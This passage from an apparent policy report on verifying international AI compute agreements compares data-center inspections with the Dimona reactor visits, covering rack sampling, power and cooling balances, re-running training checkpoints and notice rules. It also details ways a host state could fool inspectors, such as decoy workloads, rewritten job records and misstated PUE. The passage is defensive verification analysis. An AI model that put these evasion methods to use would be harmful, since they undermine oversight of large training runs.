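Even inspectors who know every room cannot examine every chip in a short visit, so they need to sample. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors confirm that a random selection of the declared chips is present. This is a good way to discover that chips have left the building, but it cannot reveal undeclared chips, because the sample is drawn only from the declared ones.

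To find undeclared chips they have to work in the other direction, choosing racks on the floor and looking for them in the declaration. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the basic tool, a unique identifier on each chip that inspectors can match with the declared inventory. Suppose the 70 undeclared racks stand among the 700 declared ones, and the inspectors pick 30 of the 770 at random:

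- Chance that the first rack is a declared one: 700 ÷ 770 ≈ 91 percent
- Chance that all 30 are declared: (700 ÷ 770) × (699 ÷ 769) × … × (671 ÷ 741) ≈ 5 percent
- Chance of finding at least one undeclared rack: about 95 percent

Checking 47 racks would raise the chance to 99 percent. But if the undeclared racks are in a hall missing from the inspectors' list, the chance is zero, even if the inspectors check all 700 racks in the other halls. The measuring and tracing therefore have to come before the sampling. A team that only sampled could accurately report that every rack it checked was in order and still miss the undeclared racks.

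Sampling also gets weaker as the violation gets smaller. A host that needed only 10²⁵ operations could perform them in about 231 days with seven undeclared racks, and a sample of 30 racks would include at least one of the seven only about 26 percent of the time. To raise that chance back to 95 percent, inspectors would have to check about 245 of the 707 racks. If training becomes more efficient and needs fewer operations, inspectors will therefore have to spend longer on site or accept a lower chance of detection.

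These figures assume that inspectors recognize an undeclared rack when they reach it. A copied identifier might look valid on its own, so inspectors should record every identifier they read and look for duplicates within the site and at other sites. The figures also assume that no one moves the racks during the inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes posting inspectors at the exits to check whatever leaves a room that their colleagues have not yet inspected. The inspectors should draw the random numbers themselves, on site, once they are watching the exits.

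Random choice works less well for rooms. If the 1964 team had picked three of Dimona's ten or so warehouses and garages at random, it would have had about a 30 percent chance of entering any particular one. When a violation could fit in a single room, it is better for inspectors to look inside every room that has enough space and power for it, and to choose randomly among the rest.

### Coming back

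A second visit lets inspectors see what they missed on the first, as the 1965 team did with the laundry and the medical center. But partial tours in different years do not add up to one complete tour, because a host can move equipment in the meantime. At Dimona, one team saw crates in a cell, and a year later the next team accepted without looking that it held filters. Both accounts may have been true, but neither visit established what was in the cell on any other day.

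Repeat visits are more useful when inspectors have their own record to compare with. With a laser scan from the first visit, they could quickly find a wall that had moved or a new opening in a floor. They should also keep a list of places that no team has entered and start the next visit there. At Dimona that was hard to arrange because the Israelis largely controlled the timetable.

### Areas that belong to other customers

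A host may object that it has no right to show some parts of the building. Many data centers rent space to several customers, and an operator may have promised a bank, a hospital or an AI company that no outsider will go near its machines. The objection is reasonable, but a dishonest host could use it to hide a hall if inspectors accept it without checking the tenant's area some other way.

Inspectors can avoid most of the conflict by asking only for what they need to know, which is whether the room contains AI chips and roughly how many. They can learn this without seeing a screen or reading any data. Baker and colleagues consider facts about who owns chips much less sensitive than facts about how the owners use them. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The host's staff could accompany the inspectors throughout, as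 has long been normal in nuclear arms control, and the tenant could cover labels and screens beforehand.

Inspectors could check many rooms without entering them. A closed room with a 200-kilowatt supply could not run two racks at more than 100 kilowatts each. If inspectors traced the room's cables themselves and found no other source of power, they could set it aside as too small to matter. They could not do this for a closed room with a 7-megawatt supply.

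Some tenants will refuse even a count. An AI company might not want a rival to learn how many chips it has, and an intelligence agency might not want foreigners in the room under any conditions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access at sensitive sites in exchange for more automated monitoring, though they concede that other countries might find such exceptions unfair. If no method gave enough assurance, the draft would require the host to switch off the AI hardware, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. Few tenants would readily accept a shutdown, so the prospect of one might make an escorted count more attractive.

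If a room with a large power supply keeps running but stays closed to inspectors, they should limit their conclusions to the rooms they have checked. The 1964 team acknowledged that it had not entered some buildings, but it still applied its conclusions to the whole of Dimona.

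## Checking workloads and power and cooling records

Inspectors need records to learn what a site's equipment did in the months before their visit, because a tour shows them only what equipment is there. At Dimona, the host kept the records.

### The reactor's operating figures

The amount of plutonium a reactor makes depends mostly on how many megawatt-days of heat it has produced. The 1965 team estimated that Dimona could make 8 to 9 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran at its declared 26 megawatts for 85 percent of the time. That is about one gram per megawatt-day. According to the report that Brown sent to Congress, the Israelis gave the team these figures for the reactor's operation so far:

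- At 5 megawatts, from June to August 1964: 315 megawatt-days
- At 10 megawatts, from September: 180 megawatt-days
- At 26 megawatts, from December 7: 1,144 megawatt-days
- Total: 1,639 megawatt-days, or roughly 1.6 kilograms of plutonium

Each figure is a whole number of days multiplied by the stated power: 63 days at 5 megawatts, 18 at 10 and 44 at 26. Someone had probably calculated them from a list of running days rather than from an instrument that recorded heat. That is a reasonable way to brief a visitor, but any error in the stated power or the number of days would have made the total wrong too. Before the visit, the State Department had asked for the operating records and for the right to make independent measurements of the reactor's production. According to Cohen and Burr, Prime Minister Eshkol refused because such terms would make the visit look like an inspection.

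According to the Atomic Energy Commission, the next team saw a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since January 1965, but thought research was the more likely use. In its preliminary *Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967), the 1967 team put the reactor's output at about 29 percent of the possible megawatt-days and took this as a sign that experiments set the schedule. Six weeks earlier, the State Department's intelligence bureau had passed on a claim from sources in Tel Aviv that the reactor was running at full capacity for weapons. If the sources were right, it was making about three times as much plutonium as the team believed. Cohen and Burr do not know whether anyone told the team about the claim.

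### The uranium balance

The 1965 team also tried to account for the site's uranium. The Israelis had recorded 12 tonnes in French-made fuel, about 10 tonnes from foreign ore concentrate and 3 tonnes from a pilot plant in Haifa, for a total of 25. The team traced 24.31 tonnes by reading the site's master log, questioning staff separately and counting what it could see. It spot-checked amounts against record sheets with Hebrew column headings. The missing 0.69 tonnes, less than 3 percent of the total, could easily have been rounding and scrap.

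Much of the uranium was in solution, so inspectors could not count it by eye. In 1964 the U.S. Inspection Team had looked at tanks that supposedly held about 9½ tonnes of uranium. The team could not confirm the amount because it did not know whether the gauges were accurate and had only the Israelis' word for the concentration.

The team learned more by asking several people the same question. The engineer who had designed the Haifa plant said that it could make 3 tonnes of uranium a year and dated from 1958, which implied that Israel might have about 15 tonnes of its own. Pratt seemed agitated and disputed this, and the engineer settled on 3 tonnes in total. The next day, the plant's manager said about one tonne. The team found the plant's equipment small, old and corroded, so the lower figures are believable and the confusion may have been honest, though none of the answers came from a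 production record.

In 1967 the Israelis said that no more ore concentrate had reached Dimona. The visitors believed this, though they noted that they could check it only by opening every container in the plant, which they had no time to do.

### Spare cooling and idle plants

Even when logs are wrong, the size of the equipment limits what a site can do. The 1964 team found that the reactor had three loops of coolant piping, each able to remove about 13 megawatts of heat. Two loops were enough for the declared 26 megawatts. The Israelis called the third a spare and said all three could not run together because the pressure would lift the fuel. The team thought this might be true, but also thought that fairly simple design changes would make the full capacity usable.

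Three loops could remove 39 megawatts, 50 percent more than the declared power, and a reactor running at that power would have made about 50 percent more plutonium in the same time. In 1965 the Israelis acknowledged that two loops could support 32.5 megawatts. The site's two cooling towers, however, were conservatively rated at 15 megawatts each, which fits the declared power better. Spare equipment is normal engineering practice and proves nothing by itself, but inspectors who find it should work out the most the site could produce as well as what the host says it produces.

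The slowdown that the staff complained about in 1965 was also visible in the buildings. In the uranium metal plant, plastic covered the pumps, the floor was clean and dry, and five men did the remaining work, down from a normal staff of 40 to 45. The fuel workshop had kept 10 of its roughly 40 people.

But Dimona already had enough uranium to load the reactor three times, which the team estimated could yield 10 to 20 kilograms of plutonium, so a weapons program could have managed without either plant for some time. The team also recognized that the Israelis could restart both plants at short notice. Similarly, racks that are switched off during a data center visit would show only that the host isn't using those chips that day.

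### The alleged control room

Bunk's *How Israel Deceived the United States About Its Nuclear Weapons Program* quotes Hersh's description of the false control room. The room had false panels and computer-driven instruments that seemed to measure the heat from a 24-megawatt reactor at full power. Technicians held long practice sessions there before the Americans came.

The sources that Miller mentioned support the existence of the room, but these details come from Hersh. Cohen and Burr write that the staff spent weeks preparing for each visit and disguised parts of the site to give a false picture of how Israel used the reactor. One of Hersh's details fits poorly, because Israel's first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, had publicly given the reactor's power as 24 megawatts in 1960, but the visiting teams heard 26. This leaves some doubt about the room's exact purpose.

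The visitors could have calculated the reactor's actual power without looking at a panel, by using their own flow meter and thermometers on the coolant pipes. The pump in each coolant loop moved 900 cubic meters an hour, and the coolant warmed by about 12 degrees Celsius as it passed through the core, so each loop removed roughly 14 megawatts of heat. But these measurements would have shown the reactor's power only on the day of the visit.

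### Decoy workloads

A host could put on a similar display at a data center with a decoy workload, a permitted job run during an inspection so that the chips appear to be doing what the host declared. This parallel is an inference, since nothing at Dimona involved such software. The decoy could be genuine work, such as answering real customers' questions. Inspectors who watched 50,000 chips do this would have good evidence of what the chips did during the visit, but if they came for one day a year, they would see only about 0.3 percent of the chips' working time.

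The chips' power use would not identify the job either. A chip draws power to calculate and to move data in and out of its memory, and it wastes some whenever it is on. A job that moves a lot of data but calculates little can therefore draw as much power as one with the opposite mix. Baker and colleagues report that the share of a chip's capacity in use ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. They think a power reading might at best narrow the possibilities to a "menu of options", such as a certain amount of training or a different amount of work for users.

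Changes in power use over time might show whether a data center is training a model or answering users, but Baker and colleagues consider this evidence too coarse to verify a specific rule. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of classification to be difficult when a state is trying to defeat it. They think it could work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code, so that they could learn what known jobs look like.

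Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to limit the network. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections inside the group but only slow ones to the rest of the site. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would then have less need to identify each job. This would work for a site that only serves users, but a host that had declared large training runs there could not accept it.

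### Records from between visits

For most sites, inspectors would need evidence covering every day since the last visit. The register used in compute accounting could provide it if the host recorded each job's chips, start and finish times, code, data, and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights that developers save during training).

A host could write such a register the night before an inspection. To rule this out, the host could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file when it creates the file. The fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, reveals almost nothing about them but changes completely if anyone alters the file. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for checking the integrity of training, would have developers post a plan in advance that specifies the data, model design, settings and procedure. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also require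 states to report large training runs before they begin, and its monitoring body could refuse a run without enough access to data.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also give the host an unpredictable value to use in a job. Any result that depends on the value must have been produced after the inspectors supplied it. They add that old records are worth keeping even if nobody can yet analyze them fully, because a host whose violation would take years may be deterred by the possibility that better methods will expose it.

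### Re-running parts of a declared job

Inspectors can test a register by re-running some of the work it lists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. The paper distinguishes such audits, which catch false declarations afterward, from checks that catch a forbidden job while it runs.

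Repeating a whole training run would be expensive, and it would not give the same model. As *SciCheck* explains, two runs with the same procedure but different random starting weights end with different weights, and both are valid. A short stretch is another matter. If the starting weights and the order of the data are fixed, a few steps of training give the same result each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The inspectors could therefore proceed as follows:

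1. The host supplies its code, data and checkpoints on computers that both sides have secured, so that its secrets don't leak.
2. The inspectors pick pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random.
3. They load the earlier checkpoint of each pair, repeat the declared steps, and compare the result with the later one.

If a tenth of the stretches in the register were false, 30 random checks would find at least one about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). But the false share could be much smaller. If a host joined the records of separate jobs and presented them as one run, only the stretches containing a join would fail a check. If one stretch in a thousand were false, 30 checks would find it about 3 percent of the time.

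Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computation on every stretch of training, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Inspectors can also test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was supposedly trained on most recently, and whether the model improved at the usual rate during training. They can require random starting weights and a random data order, which makes it much harder to arrange the data to produce a result chosen in advance.

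Researchers have tested these defenses only in limited experiments, and someone may find a way around them. Random ordering doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. Inspectors also have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. The stricter the limit, the more honest runs they will reject and the fewer false ones they will accept.

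The main gap is that inspectors can't re-run a job that the host left out of the register. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, approaches this by fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, but it does not address whether the declared jobs obey the rules.

### Comparing computing done with capacity

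Inspectors would look for missing jobs by comparing the declared computing with the chip-hours available. The result depends on how efficiently the chips worked. If each chip at the illustrative site has a theoretical peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, its 10¹⁵ useful operations per second are 40 percent of the peak. Over 231 days, or about 278 million chip-hours, the 50,000 declared chips would perform 10²⁷ useful operations.

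Now suppose that the host is honest but the inspectors assume 50 percent efficiency, a level that Baker and colleagues describe as common in training:

- 10²⁷ operations ÷ (0.5 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 8 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 222 million chip-hours
- 278 million − 222 million = 56 million chip-hours unexplained

A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours at the site's normal rate, so this honest host would appear to have had time for two such runs. The opposite mistake is worse. If the inspectors assumed 40 percent efficiency and the host had secretly reached 50, the declared jobs would seem to fill all the time when 56 million chip-hours were actually free. At the higher efficiency, that is enough for 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

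Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume a high but achievable efficiency and, if necessary, help the host reach it. They also describe two other methods, both of which still have unsolved problems. One estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use, and the other checks whether each job shows the same power pattern when inspectors run it themselves.

A host could also exaggerate how much computing its declared jobs required. Inspectors would look for near-identical jobs entered more than once and for calculations whose results are never used. Baker and colleagues expect the unused calculations to be harder to find. They conclude that methods based on outside measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared computing. These methods may not be accurate enough for an agreement that had to rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations at the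 illustrative site.

### The power balance

Electricity gives inspectors a check on how much equipment is running, whatever the register contains. It requires an estimate of power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Suppose that each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, and that the PUE is 1.2:

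- Declared chips: 50,000 × 1.5 kilowatts × 1.2 = 90 megawatts
- Undeclared chips: 5,000 × 1.5 kilowatts × 1.2 = 9 megawatts
- Whole site: 99 megawatts

The host could hide the extra 9 megawatts in the utility's meter reading by reporting a PUE of 1.32. The declared chips would then account for the full load, because 50,000 × 1.5 kilowatts × 1.32 = 99 megawatts. A PUE of 1.32 is unremarkable, and many older data centers have a higher one.

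| Use of electricity | Host's account | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 75 megawatts | 82.5 megawatts |
| Cooling and other support | 24 megawatts | 16.5 megawatts |
| Total | 99 megawatts | 99 megawatts |

Inspectors therefore have to measure the power used by the computers and the cooling separately, on meters the host can't alter. They could also add up the rated power of the pumps, fans and chillers. If the total were 18 megawatts and the host had declared 24 for cooling, the declared figure would be too high. This differs from Dimona, where the cooling equipment showed how far the site could exceed its declared output.

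Inspectors can also check power use by measuring how much heat the cooling water carries away. If the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius, cooling 75 megawatts of computers takes about 1,790 liters a second, and cooling 82.5 megawatts takes about 1,970. Both the power and cooling measurements are complete only if inspectors have found every power cable and water pipe. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may also need to look for backup generators without meters.

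### When honest records look wrong

The undeclared chips add only a tenth to the site's load, and ordinary uncertainty can be that large. If inspectors know a declared chip's average power draw only to within 10 percent, their estimate for all the computers could be off by 7.5 megawatts, as much as the undeclared chips draw before cooling.

Older chips are one likely source of error. If 20,000 of the declared chips were an earlier type that drew 1 kilowatt each, the computers would use 65 megawatts. Inspectors who had assumed 1.5 kilowatts for every chip would expect 75 megawatts and find an unexplained shortfall of 10 megawatts.

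Idle chips can hide undeclared ones because they draw less power, which leaves room in the expected total. If the declared chips averaged 90 percent of their full draw, they would use 67.5 megawatts, and the undeclared chips could bring the total back to 75. With a true PUE of 1.2, the utility's meter would then read the expected 90 megawatts. So inspectors need to compare power use with activity hour by hour, preferably for each rack. But an honest host also has good reasons to leave capacity idle, such as keeping spare racks to replace failed ones or testing new equipment.

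Weather also affects electricity use and computing rates. Cooling usually takes more electricity in summer, and Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that its computing rate varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day while it trained its Llama 3 model.

Some of a site's work may be unrelated to AI. Customers use AI chips for physics simulations and drug research, and a site also powers storage, ordinary processors and offices. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running simulations between saved states, much as inspectors would re-run training. For programs that analyze many separate items, such as possible drugs, inspectors could repeat the analysis for a random sample. They could check cryptocurrency mining from its results alone. A host could also move unrelated work to other kinds of chips, which would make the AI chips' records easier to interpret.

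### Mismatches worth pursuing

Inspectors should also ask whether a declared job makes sense for the organization that runs it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates comparing workloads with a customer's line of business as relatively well established and easy for the host to accept, but low in effectiveness. It recommends a follow-up investigation whenever there is reason to suspect a violation. The other mismatches in the table follow from the checks above.

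| Mismatch | Possible innocent cause | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| The host reports more power for cooling than its cooling equipment can use | Another load shares the meter | Trace and measure each branch |
| Racks that the host calls idle draw a lot of power | Testing after repairs | Compare the test records with the same hours of power data |
| A re-run stretch gives a different result | Different chips or software versions | Repeat it on the declared type of chip |
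| A job took much longer than similar ones | Poor programming or breakdowns | Examine repair records and time a short sample |
| Staff give different totals for the same work | A misunderstanding | Ask for the original production record |
| Power use changes just before a visit and changes back afterward | Planned maintenance, or a shutdown for the inspectors' safety | Compare the register and checkpoints on both sides of the change |

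Inspectors should look closely at changes in power use around the time of an announced visit, because the host knows when to start a decoy workload and when it can stop. They should collect power data for the weeks before they arrive and keep collecting it after they leave. A host might run the same decoy for months to keep the power data steady, but the chips would then be doing permitted work that whole time.

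## Setting the terms of notice and access

A host can time a decoy workload only if it knows when the inspectors are coming. Israel knew in advance about every inspection visit to Dimona, including one that the inspectors didn't know they would be making.

### The visit of 1962

In June 1962 the State Department asked Israel for a second visit to Dimona, and in mid-September it was still waiting for an answer. Two Atomic Energy Commission scientists, Thomas Haycock and Ulysses Staebler, were due in Israel that month anyway to inspect a small American-supplied reactor at Soreq. According to Cohen and Burr, in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, the scientists' host, the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, took them on an excursion to the Dead Sea. They passed near Dimona on the way back, late in the afternoon, and Ne'eman suggested dropping in on the director, whom Staebler had met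 in 1961. The director was out, so his chief engineers showed the visitors around the reactor for about 40 minutes.

Ne'eman told Cohen decades later that he had planned the detour. He wanted something shorter and less formal than the visit Washington was requesting. When the Americans kept asking for that visit, he told them the detour had been it.

The two scientists did not see the whole site, and they were unsure whether they were inspecting it or visiting as Ne'eman's guests. The Israelis offered to let them return the next morning, but the scientists declined because this would have delayed their departure by four days. They still concluded that Dimona had a research reactor, not one designed to produce plutonium. The State Department's *Second U.S. Visit to Dimona Reactor* (1962) describes the visit as satisfactory, although the scientists had arrived "without advance notification"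 and stayed only briefly.

Intelligence officials were less satisfied. A senior CIA official said the visit had not met some basic intelligence requirements, and participants at the same meeting noted that the 1961 and 1962 teams had reported different uses for some of the equipment. Even so, within weeks American diplomats told Egypt, Britain and Canada that the visit supported Israel's account, without explaining why it had been so short.

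This surprise visit favored the host because Haycock and Staebler had no list of buildings to see and no time to make one. Short notice helps inspectors only if they choose the time and arrive prepared.

### The timetable of 1965

The 1965 team landed on a Wednesday evening and asked to start at Dimona on Friday afternoon. Their escort doubted that he could get approval, because too many people would still be at work. On Thursday Igal Talmi, the physicist who represented the prime minister, added that a Friday visit would mean telling many more people its purpose. He urged the team to accept Saturday, the Jewish day of rest. The explanation is plausible for a secret site, but a Saturday visit also meant that the team would see Dimona when few people were working.

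The report that Brown forwarded to Congress describes how the team then negotiated more time at the site. The Israelis had planned to start at 9:00, but on Friday evening the team got them to agree to an earlier start, and it arrived shortly after 7:30. It received a typed schedule that left out the uranium metal plant and the fuel workshop, both wholly or partly shut down, and set aside an hour and a half for lunch. The team added both facilities and cut lunch to half an hour. If the Israelis had always meant to finish at about 18:00, the earlier start and shorter lunch raised the working time from 7½ hours to about 10.

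The scientists at the site had prepared long talks about their projects. When Talmi made clear that he did not want the visit to run into the evening, the team had to cut some of the talks short, "sometimes rather rudely". The next morning, the embassy's science attaché told the team that the ambassador would seek more time at Dimona if they thought it essential to see more buildings. The team flew home that evening, leaving several buildings unvisited.

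This schedule worked in the host's favor without requiring anyone to lie. Guests find it awkward to object to long lunches or enthusiastic scientists, but both use up time in a one-day visit and so limit what inspectors see as effectively as locked doors.

### What Washington asked for

American officials knew what better terms would be. In June 1963 Little reported that the scientific and intelligence agencies could be reasonably sure how Israel was using Dimona if American scientists visited that summer, again in June 1964, and every six months after that, with full access and enough time. The interval was six months because an operator trying to produce as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible would replace the reactor's fuel about that often, while one doing research would replace it about every two years. Prime Minister Ben-Gurion had offered annual visits.

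His successor, Eshkol, replied in August. Acting Secretary of State George Ball (1963, in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*) told Kennedy that Eshkol had carefully avoided committing to visits every six months. Read precisely, the letter allowed the scientists to examine only the reactor and did not specify how long they could stay. Ball recommended giving Eshkol the benefit of the doubt.

The State Department tried again before the 1965 visit. As Cohen and Burr recount, it asked for:

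- at least two full days on site
- full access to the reactor, the other facilities and their operating records
- independent measurements to verify what the reactor had produced
- confirmation of where any plutonium was and how Israel was using it

Eshkol rejected these terms as prejudicial to Israeli sovereignty. He said the team must come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'", and Washington did not press him. He had also delayed the visit, which took place four months after the Americans first proposed it in late September 1964. They had hoped for October.

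The measurements and the plutonium accounting would probably have helped more than the extra time, because they would have tested Israel's account of how it ran the reactor. Eshkol's distinction between guests and inspectors also mattered in practice, because a guest can only ask to see another room as a favor, while an inspector with a written right to enter can treat a refusal as a finding.

### What a host can do with the notice

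How much advance notice helps a data center's host depends on what the host wants to change. The times below are rough estimates based on ordinary computing and building work.

| Change before the inspectors arrive | Likely time | Does 24 hours' notice prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one job and start another | Minutes | No |
| Rewrite the job records | Hours to days | Only if inspectors already hold copies or digital fingerprints |
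| Rewire a group of chips or move racks | Days | Largely |
| Put up a partition | Weeks | Yes, but the host may have built it long before |
| Empty a hall or convert it to another use | Months | Yes, with the same exception |

Racks are the case where a few hours matter most. A rack of 72 chips can weigh more than a tonne, and technicians have to disconnect its power, network cables and coolant pipes before they move it. Suppose a crew needs four hours per rack and the host of the illustrative site has ten crews:

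- 70 undeclared racks × 4 hours ÷ 10 crews = 28 hours

With a week's notice, the host could remove all 70 racks without hurrying, but with six hours' notice it could remove only about 15. Inspectors who then checked 30 racks at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the remaining 55, compared with 95 percent if the host had moved none.

Short notice prevents staging that takes days to set up, such as moving equipment, filling a room with crates or rehearsing the staff. It does not help against workload changes, which can be made too quickly, or against permanent hidden rooms. Dimona had both temporary and permanent staging. A team that arrived on a day's notice might have interrupted the staff's weeks of preparation, but the reprocessing plant would still have been hidden underground.

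### Hours in existing treaties

Other agreements give inspectors much shorter notice than the Dimona teams had.

| Arrangement | Notice | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Dimona, 1965 | About four months from first request to visit | Eight visits in nine years |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), complementary access | 24 hours, or 2 hours for some places on a site that inspectors are already visiting | On the order of a hundred times a year |
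| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team lands, then up to 108 hours before it must be let in | Never |
| New START, US and Russian nuclear forces | 32 hours before the team lands, then up to 24 hours to reach the site | 328 inspections from 2011 to 2020 |

The Additional Protocol, which most states have added to their basic inspection agreements, lets IAEA inspectors request complementary access to check that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or to resolve an inconsistency in its reports. The two-hour notice rule applies when inspectors combine the request with a routine inspection or a check of the site's design (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, 2021). With 24 hours' notice, the agency can also request access to a place that the state never declared (Congressional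 Research Service, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). At such a place, however, the protocol provides mainly for environmental sampling, which has no equivalent for data centers.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. But the 12 hours before the inspection team lands and the 108 hours after add up to five days, in which a host could move all 70 racks if nobody were watching the gates. The convention partly addresses this by requiring the host to start recording departing vehicles no later than 12 hours after the team lands.

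New START, which expired in February 2026, handled notice better by giving the host country much more warning than the individual base. The host learned 32 hours ahead that a team was coming, but the inspectors named the site only after they landed. Within an hour of their naming it, the host had to stop moving the weapons there. An AI agreement could use the same rule for any state with several large data centers, though it would achieve nothing in a state with only one.

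### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

A state that requests a challenge inspection is accusing another of cheating. The accuser may have to reveal what it knows and how it found out, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that such inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful protector.

Putting an international body in charge has not solved this. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) found that 13 of the 99 arrangements in the Uppsala database provide for challenges. International bodies conduct nine of those 13, though they run only about a fifth of all arrangements. The chemical weapons inspectorate, an international body, has never carried out a challenge inspection, because a member state has to request one first.

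Under New START, each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Both sides were expected to use them, so an inspection was not an accusation, and the host could not infer from it what the other side suspected. Routine short-notice visits are therefore likely to be worth more to an AI agreement than a dramatic right that governments are afraid to use.

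The same reluctance affected the Dimona visits. American officials wrote "inspection" in their internal papers but said "visit" to Israeli diplomats to avoid offending them.

### Random dates

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centers, including surprise ones, as possible today, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Random dates make each visit count for more. If inspectors choose their dates at random, they have a good chance of arriving during the 231-day hidden run at the illustrative site:

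- One visit a year: 231 ÷ 365 ≈ 63 percent chance that it falls during the run
- Four visits a year: 1 − (134 ÷ 365)⁴ ≈ 98 percent chance that at least one does

Inspectors who visit during the run may not detect it, since the host can still switch jobs in minutes. But the undeclared racks would be in place, and the host would need records that account for the days just before the visit.

Shorter runs are much harder to catch. Four random visits a year have only about a 23 percent chance of overlapping with the 23-day run that would reach 10²⁵ operations. Reaching 95 percent would take about 46 visits, almost one a week.

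Quotas can also make inspections predictable. START I, the predecessor of New START, allowed 15 data-update and suspect-site inspections a year but no more than two at any one facility, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Under that rule, a data center that had been inspected twice could not be inspected again that year. Inspectors can avoid this by drawing lots every day, with each site having the same small chance of a visit however recently they inspected it.

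### Inspectors who stay

Inspectors who need to visit almost every week might as well live at the site. Thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. New START dropped this arrangement and instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before new missiles left the factory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Linton Brooks, who negotiated START I, as saying that the original worry about a large secret stock of spare missiles and launchers had not proved genuine.

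Scher and Thiergart propose similar monitoring at the gates of data centers and think it could be ready in less than two years. Sites' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Monitoring the gates would make it very hard to move racks in or out before an inspection. It can catch a missile because the missile has to leave the factory, but it can miss a forbidden training run that begins and ends inside the building. Resident inspectors would therefore need the right to pick a rack at any hour and ask what it was running.

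Resident inspectors would also be expensive. One post staffed around the clock needs about five people, so a team of 30 could staff six posts. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. Gate guards do not need to be AI engineers, but someone on the team has to understand the host's explanation of a computing job. There is also a risk that inspectors who live beside a site for years will make friends there, so an inspectorate would want to rotate them.

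A domestic version is under discussion in the United States. In November 2026 three members of Congress published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and requirements for safety plans and incident reports. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

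These evaluators would work for the host's own government and would test models rather than count racks, so a rival state could not rely on them as its inspectors. They could still make later international access easier, because companies would already have practice working with outsiders in the building.

### Automatic triggers

The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would remove the need for an accusation, but the threshold is hard to set. If 100 monitored sites each produced one false alarm a year, from a heat wave or a batch of repairs, inspectors would make 100 unnecessary trips a year. A threshold high enough to prevent those trips might miss the illustrative site's undeclared chips, which add a tenth to its load. The researchers list calibrating the triggers among the work still to do.

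It seems best to combine random visits to every large site with triggers that temporarily raise a site's chance of selection. A false alarm would then do little harm, and the host could not tell whether a trigger or random selection had led to a visit.

### Sovereignty, trade secrets and stolen models

Eshkol's objection on grounds of sovereignty was not unusual. Belfield notes that Soviet opposition to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead. Inspections eventually became acceptable partly because each side could inspect the other, as at Votkinsk and in Utah. The Dimona visits gave Israel no such access in return. Two states with large data centers could offer each other the same access, but a state that only hosts another country's chips would have less to gain from such an exchange.

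Commercial secrets call for managed access, meaning that inspectors enter under agreed limits that protect the secrets but still let inspectors answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Removing papers and covering equipment would do little harm to an inspection of a data center. Logging off computers could end the job that inspectors had come to check, so an AI agreement should let the host turn screens away but not stop the job.

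Managed access also conflicts with short notice, because an honest host needs time to protect its secrets. The US rules for IAEA complementary access, in the *Code of Federal Regulations*, let a government advance team visit the location first to identify sensitive technology. A dishonest host could use the same time to stage the site. The host could instead do this work when it declares the site, by agreeing on a route, fitting permanent covers and listing sensitive rooms. Two hours' notice should then be enough for an inspection.

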